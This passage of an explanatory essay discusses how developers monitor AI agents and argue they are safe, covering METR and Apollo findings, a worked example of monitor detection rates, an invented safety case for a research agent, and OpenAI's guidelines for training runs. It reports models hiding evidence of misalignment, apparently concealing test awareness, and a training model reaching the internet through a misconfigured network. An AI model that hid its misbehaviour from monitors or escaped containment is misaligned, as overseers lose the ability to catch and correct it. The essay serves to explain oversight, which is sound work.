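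The argument supports OpenAI's practices better than it supports the model's safety. Catching an agent that cheats openly shows that the monitors work on open cheating. An agent with a more serious aim would have more reason to conceal it, and in some of the incidents OpenAI had shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. The slow discovery of the Hugging Face attack, only weeks after METR's remark, is another reason for caution.

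METR itself said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less visibly, because they might have learned to evade detection. A made-up example shows why the numbers alone can't settle this:

| Model | Runs with misbehaviour | Share that monitors catch | Runs flagged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 80% | 1.6% |
| New model, if it behaves better | 0.5% | 80% | 0.4% |
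| New model, if it hides better | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |

The supervisor sees a fall from 1.6% to 0.4% in both cases.

Something similar had already happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which also had early access, found that the model mentioned far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. It may have recognised tests less often, or recognised them without writing about it. METR found that the same model showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment, which makes it harder to accept that less frequent recognition is the whole explanation.

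To distinguish the explanations, a supervisor has to measure the detection rate again for each new model. Planted violations help, but if they copy the old model's open cheating, the monitors may catch them all and still miss whatever the new model does. Comparing transcripts with records the agent doesn't write is a stronger test. The supervisor also needs to know whether training penalised flagged runs, because the model may then have learned to avoid the flag instead of the behaviour. Outsiders who get a model shortly before release usually can't check any of this, and METR says they would need deep access to the company's systems to do so.

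### A safety case for one research agent

The engineer could answer her manager with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. Anthropic thinks that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety is probably infeasible, and that a safety case should ideally give an upper limit for the probability of catastrophe. A full safety case could run to hundreds of pages.

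This very short example uses invented evidence. Its overall claim is that, for the next three months, the agent can work unattended on training scripts on the company's shared machines without causing damage that takes more than a day to undo.

| Supporting claim | Evidence from logs and tests | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't stop other people's jobs | Its account lacks the permission, and 200 attempts from that account failed | There is no other route, such as a colleague's password in a file |
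| It can't reach the internet | Another agent spent a week trying to get out, and the network log shows no outside connection | The network has no flaw that this agent could find and the other couldn't |
| It breaks other rules in fewer than 0.2% of runs | Reviewers found no violation in 3,000 random runs, and they catch half of planted ones | Real violations are as easy to spot as planted ones, and future work resembles past work |
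| The monitor stops most violations in time | It stopped all 30 staged violations | It would do as well against violations nobody staged |
| The company can undo the rest within a day | Staff restored a backup in three hours and opened the files | The damage stays within what the backup covers |
| The agent isn't deliberately hiding violations | Its transcripts match the machines' own logs, and its reasoning text shows no such plan | It writes down its real plans, and the logs cover everything that matters |

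If the company expects 10,000 runs in the three months, the third claim allows up to 20 violations. By the rule of three, 30 successes out of 30 show that the monitor misses fewer than about 10% of violations, so on average no more than two of the 20 would get past it. But this estimate holds only if the monitor can recognise the violations that reviewers miss. If both overlook the same kind, as many as 20 could get through, and the company would depend entirely on the restrictions and the backup.

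The assumption about the network has failed at a much larger company. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that on 20 September a research model in training at OpenAI got limited internet access through a misconfigured part of the network. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

The manager has to decide whether to accept each assumption in the last column. He might accept the one about the backup but refuse to rely on the one about hidden violations, in which case the agent would need tighter restrictions before the weekend. The case also has to include its limits. If somebody gives the agent a new model, the evidence about its behaviour no longer applies. The engineer would also have to repeat the tests of the permissions and the backup, because a more capable model might find a way round them.

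### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI has begun to apply the same idea to the training of its largest models. In August, it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On 29 September, it published guidelines for documenting why such a run is safe enough to go ahead.

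The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three groups of safeguards. For alignment, developers would clean the training data, penalise exploits and hide the models' reasoning text from automatic graders. They would also track whether models recognise tests, and block a run if the results cross set thresholds. For containment, they would use partly trained models to attack the test environments and find gaps. For monitoring, they would store transcripts where nobody can alter them and set up alerts that notify a person on call and automatically pause the run.

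The proposal did not strictly require a finished safety case before a run could continue. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. The guidelines also did not cover the use of models after training. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

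Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried them out in full, but he doubts that even all of them together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that an argument that lists risks one by one can address every listed risk and still miss one that nobody listed. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. That would make the record much more informative, because the number of successful violations depends on how good the safeguards are as well as on how the model behaves.

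Approval would come from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to stop a run isn't limited to one level of management.

Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, has a more basic objection, that OpenAI assumes the training must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks OpenAI shouldn't train its models until it can guarantee that they won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. Mowshowitz would accept some risk if OpenAI could and would pay for the worst possible damage, but not if the damage had no limit.

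No sample of runs could meet Heelan's standard, since even three million clean runs don't rule out a violation. A company could come closer to meeting it by training models on machines with no outside connection. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, but the September escape shows that this isolation needs constant testing.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that all developers should have to prove their safeguards are adequate before their models cross each agreed level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want the test for the first level to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI finds that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. Its leaders left open who would enforce the requirement.
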